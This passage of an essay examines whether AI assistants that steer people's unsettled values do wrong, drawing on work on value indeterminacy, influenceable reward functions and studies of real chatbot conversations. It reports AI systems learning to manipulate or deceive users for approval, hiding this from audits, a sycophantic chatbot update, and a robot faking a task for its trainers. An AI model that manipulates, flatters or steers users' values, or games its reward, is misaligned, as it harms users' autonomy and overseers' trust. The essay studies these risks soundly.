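
Armstrong and Mindermann prove formal versions of steps 2 and 3 for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which these instructions are short. (They need this restriction because someone could rig a language to give the correct account the shortest program.) Step 4 is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. Even if step 4 is false, we still can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

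An AI therefore needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which it cannot get from observation alone. People rely on such assumptions constantly, and they must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being foolish.

The theorem does not prove premise 1. It applies to the twin as much as to Mara, so if it showed that Mara's values were indeterminate, it would also show that nobody had settled values. The satisfaction test would then forbid nothing.

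Facts about a person also go beyond her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that she probably will, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think, from his confident play, that she will probably lose. Her call is the same in both cases. Someone who could read the procedure in her head might be able to tell which motive she had, but only if he knew what its parts stood for, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

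The theorem does show where to look for indeterminacy, namely among the sensible accounts that remain once we have added assumptions to rule out the silly ones. For some people and some questions, it seems unlikely that exactly one will remain. A respondent in the journalist survey might value a free press but lose sight of it when the word "communist" comes up first. She might instead put national security first but give way under pressure to seem fair. Or her values might really vary with the setting. All three accounts are sensible, and each would explain her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgments about rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and within one person. In a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, some participants reversed their earlier opinion after hearing an argument about which choice in a puzzle was rational.

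Even whether an AI has overwritten a value depends on which account of the person's values one accepts. Suppose the assistant talks the twin into the private life. Perhaps she still values public work and the assistant has stopped her from acting on it. Or perhaps she has been rational throughout, and has always valued public work if left alone and the private life if talked into it. Her behaviour fits both descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann think any reasonable observer would consider such a conditional value very improbable, but that judgment is itself an assumption that cannot be inferred from her behaviour.

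### Learning values without a true target

In *Goodhart*, Steiner accepts that several sensible accounts of a person may remain, and bases an approach to value learning on that possibility. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. For example, dolphins rewarded for each piece of rubbish they bring in may learn to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. People usually apply the law to AI by supposing that a person has true values, that the AI learns an approximation of them, and that powerful optimisation makes the two diverge.

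Steiner holds that people have no true values for an AI's approximation to miss. People are physical systems, and describing them as wanting things requires choosing a model. Several models may describe the same person acceptably. In his view, the AI should aim for somewhere within the "fuzzy blob" of values that people could reasonably attribute to us. It should not assign each model a probability of being correct, because there may be no hidden fact that would make any of them correct.

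This makes it harder to say what counts as an error, though some cases remain simple. In one experiment, people trained a robot to pick up a ball, and it learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to pick the ball up. On any acceptable model of the trainers, they wanted the ball picked up, so this was an error.

Where acceptable models of people disagree, Steiner proposes describing an AI's errors in terms of how people want to be interpreted. An AI can go wrong by modelling people in a way that their meta-preferences reject, by resolving a conflict between models in a way that they dislike, or by pushing the world into a state so strange that it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. The proposal is circular, since the AI has to model people to learn how they want to be modelled. Steiner acknowledges this and thinks it acceptable.

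This approach lets a designer accept much indeterminacy and still criticise an AI's conduct, but it gives Mara little protection. An assistant that steers her into the private life stays within the values people could reasonably attribute to her, and that life is ordinary enough for talk of preferences to make sense. On Steiner's account, the assistant errs only if she minds how it resolved the question, and she may have no settled view about that. Steiner also wants AIs to be cautious about moving people into situations where the models of them diverge. A commenter on his essay pointed out that this may not always be possible, because the future will differ from the past whatever the AI does.

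### Facts that might close the gaps

Steiner and Armstrong both infer from the difficulty of finding a person's values that, on some questions, there are none to find. Someone who believes that people have real preferences despite inconsistent answers could object that a room still has a temperature even if a thermometer gives different readings on different walls. The experiments partly support this objection, since the students ranked keyboards and annoyances consistently even though the prices they gave varied with their social security numbers. Better methods might find stable preferences in the harder cases too.

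It is hard to say which fact the better methods would uncover. Averaging thermometer readings works because their errors scatter around the true temperature. But suppose a respondent would admit communist journalists if asked about them second and refuse them if asked first. Averaging her two answers gives a tie, which matches neither answer, and nothing about her determines that the two orders should count equally. What she would conclude after long reflection might seem a better guide, but that could depend on where the reflection starts, a problem that belongs with the limits based on reflection. This doesn't refute the hidden-preference view, but its defenders need to explain what makes the hidden preference hers.

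Moral realists reply instead that some things are good or right whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Suppose it is a fact that ten years of public service make a better life than ten years of games. An assistant that steers Mara into the games has then led her away from the better life, even if choosing the games conflicts with none of her own rankings.

If this is a fact about what is good rather than about Mara, her values are still indeterminate in the sense used here. The realist's objection then leaves premise 1 intact and applies to premise 2, on the grounds that an AI could satisfy all of Mara's preferences and still do badly by her. Some realists might go further and argue that when Mara says she wants to spend her remaining years well, she means in whatever way really is good, much as people who wanted water before anyone had heard of hydrogen wanted the substance that chemists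 later analysed. On this view, the moral facts settle what her values imply, and she does not know the answer, so the stipulation that she knows everything relevant was false.

This seems to me the best available argument that premise 1 is mistaken, but it needs more than realism.

It also requires that the moral facts favour one of the two lives. A realist can think that both are good and neither is better, or that no fact settles how much usefulness is worth how much enjoyment. Even if there is an answer, an AI would have to find it, and Armstrong observes that philosophers rarely resolve their ethical disagreements and that accident probably influences their positions too. Realism does make the choice of normative assumptions needed to interpret people less arbitrary. If there are facts about what is worth wanting, those assumptions can be correct or incorrect, and the choice between them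 no longer depends only on what an observer happens to share with the person she observes.

Other opponents point to a stable core of human values, such as the aversion to agony. Derek Parfit, a realist, argued that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, even someone who lacks that desire. Non-realists can still agree that the aversion is close to universal and that changing the order of questions will not remove it. This core rules out the backwards account on which a person screaming in pain is getting what she wants. It also means that an assistant that led Mara into a life of torment would not be completing her values.

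The broad values that people share across cultures (Kanwal and Tran mention security, achievement and benevolence) don't settle whether someone should join the school board. Both of the lives open to her are safe and pleasant, and both are compatible with those values. Some values that seem to be part of this shared core may also have begun by accident. Armstrong suggests that a value someone holds by chance can become very strong if others attack it, and eventually become part of her identity, even though she might have held the opposite value in a slightly different world.

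### How much indeterminacy the steering argument needs

The argument requires only that some important questions about human values be open. It would face a problem if most human values were indeterminate, since the satisfaction test is plausible only because people have settled values for an AI to respect.

It is reasonable to think that human values leave some questions open. The experiments mostly concern keyboards, noises and survey answers, and do not show that anyone's choice of a way of life is open. But they suggest that when people have never settled how to trade off two things they care about, an accidental influence can settle it for them, and large choices often involve trade-offs that a person has never had to make before. In fifty years, people will presumably also face new questions on which no one yet has a position. As Armstrong notes, nobody now cares whether Richard the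 Lionheart and Philip Augustus of France failed in their feudal duties to each other, and nobody in their day worried about reforming the law on medical negligence.

Whether this is enough depends on how the argument is used. If it is used to warn about what a persuasive AI could do while passing the satisfaction test, it requires only that some important questions are open for some people. Defending a particular act of steering requires knowing that the question is open for the person being steered, and none of the evidence so far provides a reliable way to tell an open question from a preference she has but hasn't yet discovered. An assistant that treated everyone who hesitates the way it treats Mara would sometimes steer people away from what they already wanted.

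## Why maximising satisfaction rewards steering, and how far AI systems do it

An AI can steer someone's values on a question without knowing that she hasn't settled it. If developers train an assistant to leave its users satisfied, and some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, the assistant may learn to move people towards the easier ones. This can happen even though nobody intended it and the assistant has no record of which users had settled views beforehand.

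The arithmetic about Mara's retirement compared final outcomes and left out the time it takes to change someone's mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes that time and examines which actions score best when an AI can change the preferences people use to judge it.

### Letting the AI's actions change the reward

Engineers usually describe an AI that acts over time as a Markov decision process. It consists of possible states of the world, actions the AI can take, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected total reward over a horizon of H steps. Using the reward to represent what a person wants means assuming that she wants the same thing throughout.

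Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world and A is the set of actions, as before. Θ is the set of evaluative states the person could be in. Each θ covers everything that affects her judgment of what the AI does, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score she would give, in evaluative state θ, to an action a that takes the world from s to s′. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the person's next evaluative state, so an action can change either or both.

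"Maximise the reward" is an incomplete instruction, because the same action may score high under one evaluative state θ and low under another. A policy is optimal for a given θ if it earns the highest total reward when every step is scored using that θ. If no policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach, the situation is normatively ambiguous. Someone then has to decide which evaluative states count, because the mathematics does not determine this.

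Normative ambiguity differs from indeterminacy. A person's preferences may be perfectly definite at every moment and still conflict from one moment to the next.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob uses an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him one, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step; otherwise, he is his ordinary self. He scores the two actions as follows.

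| Who is judging | Leave him alone | Show him a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Ordinary Bob never wants to see this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but once he is one, he always wants to see it, even if he recovers. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

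A designer might tell the AI to satisfy Bob's preferences at each moment, his final preferences, or his initial ones. These targets are the sums over all steps of R_θt, R_θH and R_θ0 respectively, where θt is Bob's evaluative state at step t, θH is his final state and θ0 is his initial state. The table gives the totals over three steps if Bob starts as his ordinary self.

| Target | Always leave him alone | Always show him conspiracy theories |
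|---|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final preferences | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |
| Initial preferences | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |

Under the first target, the AI loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory because Bob hates it. But it also converts him, so the AI gains 100 points for each of the next two. Over H steps, always showing him conspiracy theories earns 100(H − 2) points and leaving him alone earns 10H, so converting him gives the higher score when there are at least three steps.

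Measuring satisfaction by Bob's final preferences gives the AI even more freedom. Once converted, Bob approves in retrospect of everything, including the item that converted him, so his original objection no longer lowers measured satisfaction. Converting him therefore raises it even if there is only one step.

The satisfaction test would forbid both, but neither target includes the test's protection for settled preferences. The first counts Bob's objection but lets gains elsewhere outweigh it, and the second ignores it. A system trained on either target could therefore overwrite the settled values of Mara's twin, just as it could fill the gaps in Mara's. Mara may well be easier to steer, since she has no opposing preference that would lower the score of the first step.

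Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods resemble these targets, although the match depends on some simplifications. A recommender system that uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time collects each click from the user as she is at that moment, so it resembles the first target. People who rate a chatbot's finished answers do so after the answers have already affected them, which is closer to the second target.

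### Is Bob really worse off?

Someone might defend the first target by arguing that Bob may really be better off. If his scores are accurate, he has one bad experience followed by many good ones.

This defence requires a common scale for adding the scores of two different Bobs. Mara's case had the same problem, because an arbitrary choice of units could decide how she spent her retirement. If conversion is terrible for ordinary Bob, one could try to fix the scale by making his −100 grow with the length of time he would spend converted. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the two would keep outbidding each other.

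They also give an example in which the first target goes against a preference the person never loses. In her original state, she rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. After being influenced, she rates being left alone 25 and being influenced 20, and if the AI then leaves her alone, she returns to her original state. In both states she would rather be left alone. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI therefore overrides her consistent preference to keep her in the state where she gives higher ratings.

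Forbidding all influence is a hard way to solve the problem, as another example shows. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when she is tired, but once energised she is glad of them and wants more, even for times when she will be tired again. Her scores are the same as Bob's and change by the same rules. Yet many people who object to converting Bob would probably welcome Diana's trainer, or at least hesitate to object to it.

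No target that depends only on the scores and the transitions can permit one case and forbid the other. One could reply that the model leaves out whatever distinguishes the cases, and that a designer should identify it and add it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant in practice, especially as scores. They also assume that the AI knows all of a person's reward functions and how they change, so better information about her preferences would not remove the ambiguity.

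### Holding people to their first preferences

The third target protects ordinary Bob. An AI that judges everything by his initial preferences gets −300 for converting him, so it leaves him alone.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the same target rewards keeping him one. Feeding him more conspiracy theories earns 300 over three steps, while leaving him alone earns −300. If he loses interest for a while, the best policy is to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They suggest that a therapy chatbot trained on a user's first preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have questioned. Asking for the user's preferences again every few months would not necessarily help, since someone the AI has kept in the same state may repeat his earlier answers.

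An AI that serves a person's initial preferences may also change them. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate it. An assistant that maximises his initial preferences still pushes him to become one, because he initially gives that life a high score. Once he is a poet, he scores each step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it is still serving the ambition he used to have.

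An assistant that followed Derek's preferences at each moment would leave him alone, so Derek is better off under the target that is bad for ordinary Bob. The target that protects Bob makes Derek miserable.

Initial preferences give someone like Mara no protection on the open question. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in which Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can talk Taylor into either career or do nothing, and remaining stuck is the worst outcome by every standard Taylor might come to have. Taylor's initial reward function scores both careers equally, so the AI may choose either. A reward function would probably also record a tie for Mara, even though she has not yet formed a preference. Any small advantage elsewhere in the system, such as a subscription, could then decide which life the assistant leads her to.

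Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets, including some that refer to what would have happened without the AI. They find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

### Long horizons and clickbait

Changing someone's preferences often lowers their satisfaction at first and raises it later, so an AI that plans further ahead has a stronger incentive to do it. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for an AI that aims to satisfy whatever preferences the person has at each moment.

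Their theorem covers a simplified setting. The person has two possible evaluative states, an original one θ₀ and a changed one θ₁. Some action that the AI can reach moves her from the first to the second, and she cannot go back. Nothing happens by chance, and the numbers of states and actions are finite. Let s₀ be the state of the world at the start and s₁ its state just after the influence. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average reward per step, in the very long run, of following policy π from world state s and evaluative state θ. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε

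r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never change her. Then for any sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy changes her.

If the AI can get more reward per step from the changed person than it could ever get from the original one, and it has enough time, its best plan is to change her. The proof relies on reaching and using the influence in a limited number of steps, so the AI can lose only a limited amount of reward in doing so. The extra reward afterwards keeps accumulating and eventually exceeds that loss.

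Suppose Mara's twin has an assistant that can satisfy her to 6 out of 10 each year while she does public work. Talking her out of that work would take a year, which she would score at 0, but afterwards the assistant could satisfy her to 9 every year. Over H years, her scores total 6H if the assistant respects her preference and 9(H − 1) if it changes it. The totals are equal after three years. Over any longer period, changing her preference gives the higher total, such as 81 instead of 60 over ten years.

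The theorem does not show that a given assistant will steer its users. The time horizon it requires may be longer than anyone uses the product, and training may never find a policy that steers them successfully. The theorem also does not establish whether the change in users is bad, since a good teacher might satisfy its conditions.

Training AI systems to look only a short way ahead can help limit this influence. A system that never considers more than five steps cannot learn a form of influence that takes twenty. Some shorter forms of influence will also stop being worthwhile, because the system would lose more reward than it gains within those five steps.

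Clickbait shows why shortening a system's horizon does not solve the problem. A misleading headline gets a click today but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait because it counts the click but not the disillusionment, while a system with a longer horizon counts both and offers proper news instead. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

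A recommender that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait might also learn that addicted users return more often. Lengthening the planning horizon can also create an incentive to influence users and then remove it. In one constructed example, influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

Designers may not know what horizon they have chosen. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video separately, but it chose the one it predicted would lead to the most watching over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers repeatedly deploy such a system and retrain it on the results, its policy should, under idealised conditions, approach that of a system that plans ahead. Prediction errors and changing audiences may prevent this in practice.

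### What happens when developers train on user feedback

Experiments can test whether training produces the behaviour that would, in theory, score well. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. (This Williams is not the philosopher who wrote about indeterminacy.) They used reinforcement learning to train language models on approval from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when doing so won approval.

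When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the problem. Adding safety training and using other language models to filter out bad answers helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from a certain pattern of approval, but not how often real people provide that pattern. It also tested tactics for winning approval, not whether anyone's values changed.

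In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days because the chatbot had become too eager to please. The company said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. This is evidence that rewarding approval can make a deployed model behave worse, but the update changed several things at once, so the case does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

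### Value judgments in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain gave Anthropic as their affiliation. One Claude model screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the influence in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

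The study mostly rated conversations on their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, because a transcript rarely shows what the user's values are or what she did next.

People learn about morality by talking, so a study that counted every moral influence as a distortion would be useless. Sharma and colleagues count a conversation as potentially distorting a user's value judgments when she hands over her moral judgments, or her understanding of her own values, to the AI. They do not count it if the AI asks questions that help her clarify what she values, offers several perspectives without a verdict, gives her a framework for thinking, or reassures her in a crisis. Agreeing with a judgment she has already made does not count either, but giving an independent verdict on her partner's character does. Repeated disagreement from the user suggests that she is still working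 out her own view.

Two of the examples given to the rating model show how this works. In one, a user spends ten messages asking what a good person would do for a friend in an abusive relationship. The AI keeps asking about the user's concerns, and she reaches her own conclusion, so the rating is "none". In the other, a user wants to study art but their parents prefer engineering, and the AI firmly tells the user to obey them. One such answer is enough for a rating of "moderate", because the stakes are high and the AI is so confident.

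The instructions for rating actions distinguish between applying a user's values and introducing new ones. A system that recommends a job because the user has said she values stability is applying her values, but if it recommends the job because it pays more, it introduces the assumption that money should come first, which she may never have accepted.

These rules would catch some ways of steering Mara. If her assistant told her the private life was better and she took its word for it, the conversation ought to receive a high rating. But the assistant could ask her thoughtful questions and describe both lives, while making the private one sound more attractive. A rating model might well rate that conversation "none".

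A deeper difficulty is that the study defines distortion by comparison with a person's authentic values, and Mara has no authentic value about which life to choose. The practical rules can still apply to her because they concern how the AI and the user talk, but the definition behind them can't be used to tell whether distortion has occurred.

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had the potential to severely distort the user's value judgments. The most common severe category was distortion of beliefs, with a potential rate of 0.076%. At a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, between 10,000 and 100,000 could severely distort value judgments, and about 76,000 could severely distort beliefs.

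The rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and wellness and less than 1% for software development. Mara's question about how to spend her retirement would probably fall under one of the riskier subjects.

In the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments, users nearly always asked for a moral verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner's behaviour was acceptable, and they rarely challenged the answer. These users are more like Mara, who asked for advice, than like people who want to be left alone while a scheming AI presses its views on them.

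Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. In some of the latter, users sent messages the AI had drafted and immediately regretted it. They found no signs of distorted value judgments in this sample, but they warn against treating this as evidence that none occurred, because their method depends on the user returning to the same conversation and recognising the harm.

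That limitation is severe for steering. Someone whose unsettled values an AI has successfully steered is content with the result, so she has no regret for the method to detect. The study would find a rate of zero whether steering never happened or happened often and worked.

### How users rated these conversations

The same researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than average, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions.

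Users still gave above-average ratings when they appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. They gave well below-average ratings when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that their value judgments or actions had been distorted. So user ratings seem to provide some protection when people notice what has happened and dislike it, but not when they remain satisfied.

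Users chose whether to give these ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose during the year, but Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. The mix of users who gave ratings may have changed, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with a chatbot.

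A further test suggests that training on approval need not make chatbots more disempowering. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering answers, such as deciding a moral question for the user. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and selected among them using a preference model, which scores answers in training from human feedback. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The rate of disempowering answers changed little when the highest-scoring answer was picked from a larger number of candidates.

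The grading model was noisy, and the prompts do not represent ordinary use. Still, the result suggests that a broader training signal can remove most of the incentive to steer that raw ratings would create. The broader signal did not discourage steering, however, so a chatbot that already decided moral questions for people would probably continue to do so.

### Changed beliefs and changed values

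Experiments show that conversations with chatbots can change people's stated opinions. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation about one of 707 political issues raised participants' agreement with the position the AI argued for by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

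It is less clear whether these people's values changed. Whether someone supports a policy depends partly on what she thinks it would do and partly on how much she cares about the results. A woman who learns that a new tax would cost less than she feared may come to support it without caring any more or less about jobs and the climate. In the same study, methods that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate, so some participants may have changed their minds because they believed something false. That would be deception or factual error, which is a different problem from steering.

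Other experiments measure what people do. Luettgau and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2025 with about 2,300 people in Britain. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with a chatbot for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. Sharma and colleagues note that the trial found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. Mara might follow her assistant's advice just as readily, but people can take advice without adopting the adviser's values, or even agreeing with the adviser for long.

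Writing with an AI may also affect people's opinions. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with the help of an opinionated language model. The opinions in their texts shifted, and so did their own views. Again, the change could reflect a new belief, a new value, or some of each.

The dynamic-reward model does not separate beliefs from preferences either. Its evaluative state θ includes beliefs, moods and preferences because reward-learning methods pick up all three. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to say that someone's reward function has changed when she has only learned a fact. They add that separating beliefs from preferences would still require judgments about which changes an AI may cause, such as a rule that it must not benefit from making someone's beliefs less accurate.

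A small study by Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, comes closer to values themselves. In the summer of 2025, participants talked for a month with a chatbot called Day, which then inferred a profile of each person's values from the conversations. Twenty participants compared this profile with their own answers to a standard questionnaire. The two agreed moderately well, with a rank correlation of about 0.58, and five of the 20 preferred the AI's profile to the one based on their own answers.

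They had different reasons. One had misread some of the questions, and another thought her answers reflected a Korean habit of choosing the middle of the scale. In these cases the AI may well have been more accurate about values the person already had. But other participants found the AI's written reasoning so persuasive that they revised their view of themselves on the spot. They may have discovered something true, or accepted an answer to a question their values had left open, and the study could not distinguish the two. One participant thought the AI may have picked up real beliefs rather than wishes. The researchers saw a danger that an AI this persuasive could talk people into positions they do not really hold.

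Yun and colleagues did not measure whether the revised self-descriptions lasted or affected anyone's later choices. To detect steering, researchers would have to identify a trade-off that participants had not settled, keep their factual beliefs the same, and compare people who talked to different assistants. Months later, they would have to test whether participants made the same trade-off in situations the assistant had never mentioned. None of the experiments described here does all of this. There is good evidence that AI can change opinions and behaviour, but very little about how often it changes what people value.

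## What could be wrong with steering that violates no existing value

Suppose Mara's assistant steered her into the private life because that was the life it could help her enjoy most. Three years later she learns what it did, thinks it over, and says she wouldn't go back. The assistant has passed the satisfaction test, so anyone who still objects needs to explain what else was wrong with the steering.

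### Whatever she comes to value is hers

Perhaps nothing is wrong with such steering. Nothing in Mara could settle the question, so something outside her had to. For other people, that might be a parent's example, an advertisement, or the only job vacancy that month. A woman who trained as a nurse because the college was on her bus route can still be devoted to nursing, and nobody would say that the devotion isn't her own.

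Accidents of this kind shape many lives. In her mid-1980s essay *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit calls it "drifting" when people make a series of small decisions without noticing that together they fix the course of their lives. She cites research on people who drift into a career or a marriage without ever definitely deciding on it. If a career that someone drifted into can be her own, so can a retirement that she drifted into with an assistant's help.

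An AI may also be unable to stay out of the process. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, argue that in some tasks a person's standard of success becomes definite only through interaction. Someone who starts out caring equally about quality and cost may come to care more about quality after seeing that the available options cost much the same. They limit their account to standards grounded in the person's own continuing evaluation, however much the AI shapes the content of those standards. They also mention the compromise effect, in which an extra option makes the middle one more attractive. An assistant could use this effect on Mara by describing a third life, one of complete seclusion, so that the private life looked moderate. This would still meet their condition, because she would be doing her own evaluating throughout.

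The best-known example used against taking people's preferences as given is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made "adaptive preference" the standard term for a desire that has adapted to what is available. In the book's title chapter, reissued as *Sour grapes* (2016), Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just arrangement when the arrangement may have shaped those wants. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he was convinced that he would never get them, yet by that test he loses nothing if someone keeps them from him.

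Elster also argues that if people's preferences adapted without limit, anything one did would satisfy them, so the instruction to satisfy them would give no guidance. An instruction to satisfy Mara likewise gives the assistant no guidance on her open question, except to the extent that the assistant can serve one possible life better than another.

In another respect the fox is more like Mara's twin, because he wanted the grapes first, and the feeling that he would have been better off with them comes partly from that earlier desire. Elster's term also covers preferences that form under constraint without replacing earlier ones, such as those of a fox who grew up with no vine in reach and never came to want grapes. That fox is closer to Mara, and it is much less obvious that he has lost anything.

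Elster contrasts the fox, whose desires change through a process that works "behind his back", with a Stoic or Buddhist who deliberately trains his desires to fit the world. By this standard, there would be nothing wrong with Mara asking the assistant to help her learn to love a quiet life. Steering works behind her back, but so does much of upbringing.

The comparison with ordinary influences is therefore a weaker defence than it appears. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, counts conformity, resistance to novelty and obsession with novelty among the influences that reduce a person's autonomy, because the change comes from outside her. He admits that he cannot define an autonomous preference in positive terms. If he is right, fashion and advertising may be objectionable too, and people may put up with them mainly because they are hard to prevent. Familiar influences may also be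 less dangerous than new ones, because people have had generations to learn how to deal with salesmen and preachers. Values that withstand those influences might not withstand one that nobody has met before.

A matchmaker might take a bribe to introduce a woman to only one suitor, whom she then marries and loves. Her love is her own, but the matchmaker was still wrong to take the bribe. Similarly, even if Mara's new preference is fully her own, the way she came to have it may be open to criticism.

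### Why neither the earlier nor the later Mara can decide

It would be convenient if Mara herself could say whether steering wronged her. The difficulty is which Mara to ask.

Ullmann-Margalit uses "opting" only for big personal decisions that change the core of someone's beliefs and desires, that they cannot undo, and that they recognise as such when they make them. On the usual account, a rational choice is the one that best satisfies a person's desires, given their beliefs. Opting replaces those beliefs and desires, so the person can reason only from the old ones when deciding but will judge the decision by the new ones. In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of the essay, Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who put off having children because fatherhood had made all his friends boring. He eventually had a child, became boring, and was happy. She responds to the question of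 whether he chose rightly by asking who is answering it, and on whose behalf.

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks the earlier self also lacks information. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) argues that a childless person cannot know what it is like to be a parent, just as someone who has only lived in a black-and-white room cannot know what it is like to see red. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person cannot know what it is like before having it, and personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. She argues that prospective parents cannot assign a value to an experience they cannot know, so they cannot rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like.

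Critics doubt that people know so little about what a new experience will be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Harman's suggestion that bringing up a much younger sibling provides some evidence of what being a parent is like. It also describes a mystery box that seems rational to look inside because it pleases everyone who does, although none of them can describe the experience.

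Mara's problem would remain even if the critics were right. Paul is concerned with values that are unknown in advance and explicitly sets aside outcomes whose value is indeterminate. By stipulation, Mara already knows the relevant facts about both lives, so a trial month of each wouldn't teach her any that she lacked, though it might well start to form a preference.

The later Mara has an answer, but the steering produced it. Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines a person who could become a vampire and whose friends and relatives have all done so and warmly recommend it. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence if the change also altered what they care about. Mara might likewise recommend her own life whether she ran the flood committee or stayed at home with her games, and the assistant has decided which of those lives she will have.

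Consulting both the earlier and the later self does not solve the problem, as Pettigrew shows with an example of two people deciding whether to adopt a child. The numbers represent how highly each person values each life.

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

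The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after she adopts, so a nudge to adopt would pass a test based on her preferences at both times. Yet after adopting she gives her life a value of 12, whereas she would have continued to give it a value of 120 if she had not adopted.

Pettigrew's remedy is to score each life by a weighted average of the values that the person's different selves give it. Suppose she gives her present self three quarters of the weight. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, less than the 120 for remaining child-free, so the nudge fails the test. For the happy parent, adopting scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, more than the 12 for remaining child-free, so the nudge passes even though she now firmly prefers not to adopt. Her present self would need about 97% of the weight to block it. Such a test could protect Mara's twin much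 less than the satisfaction test does.

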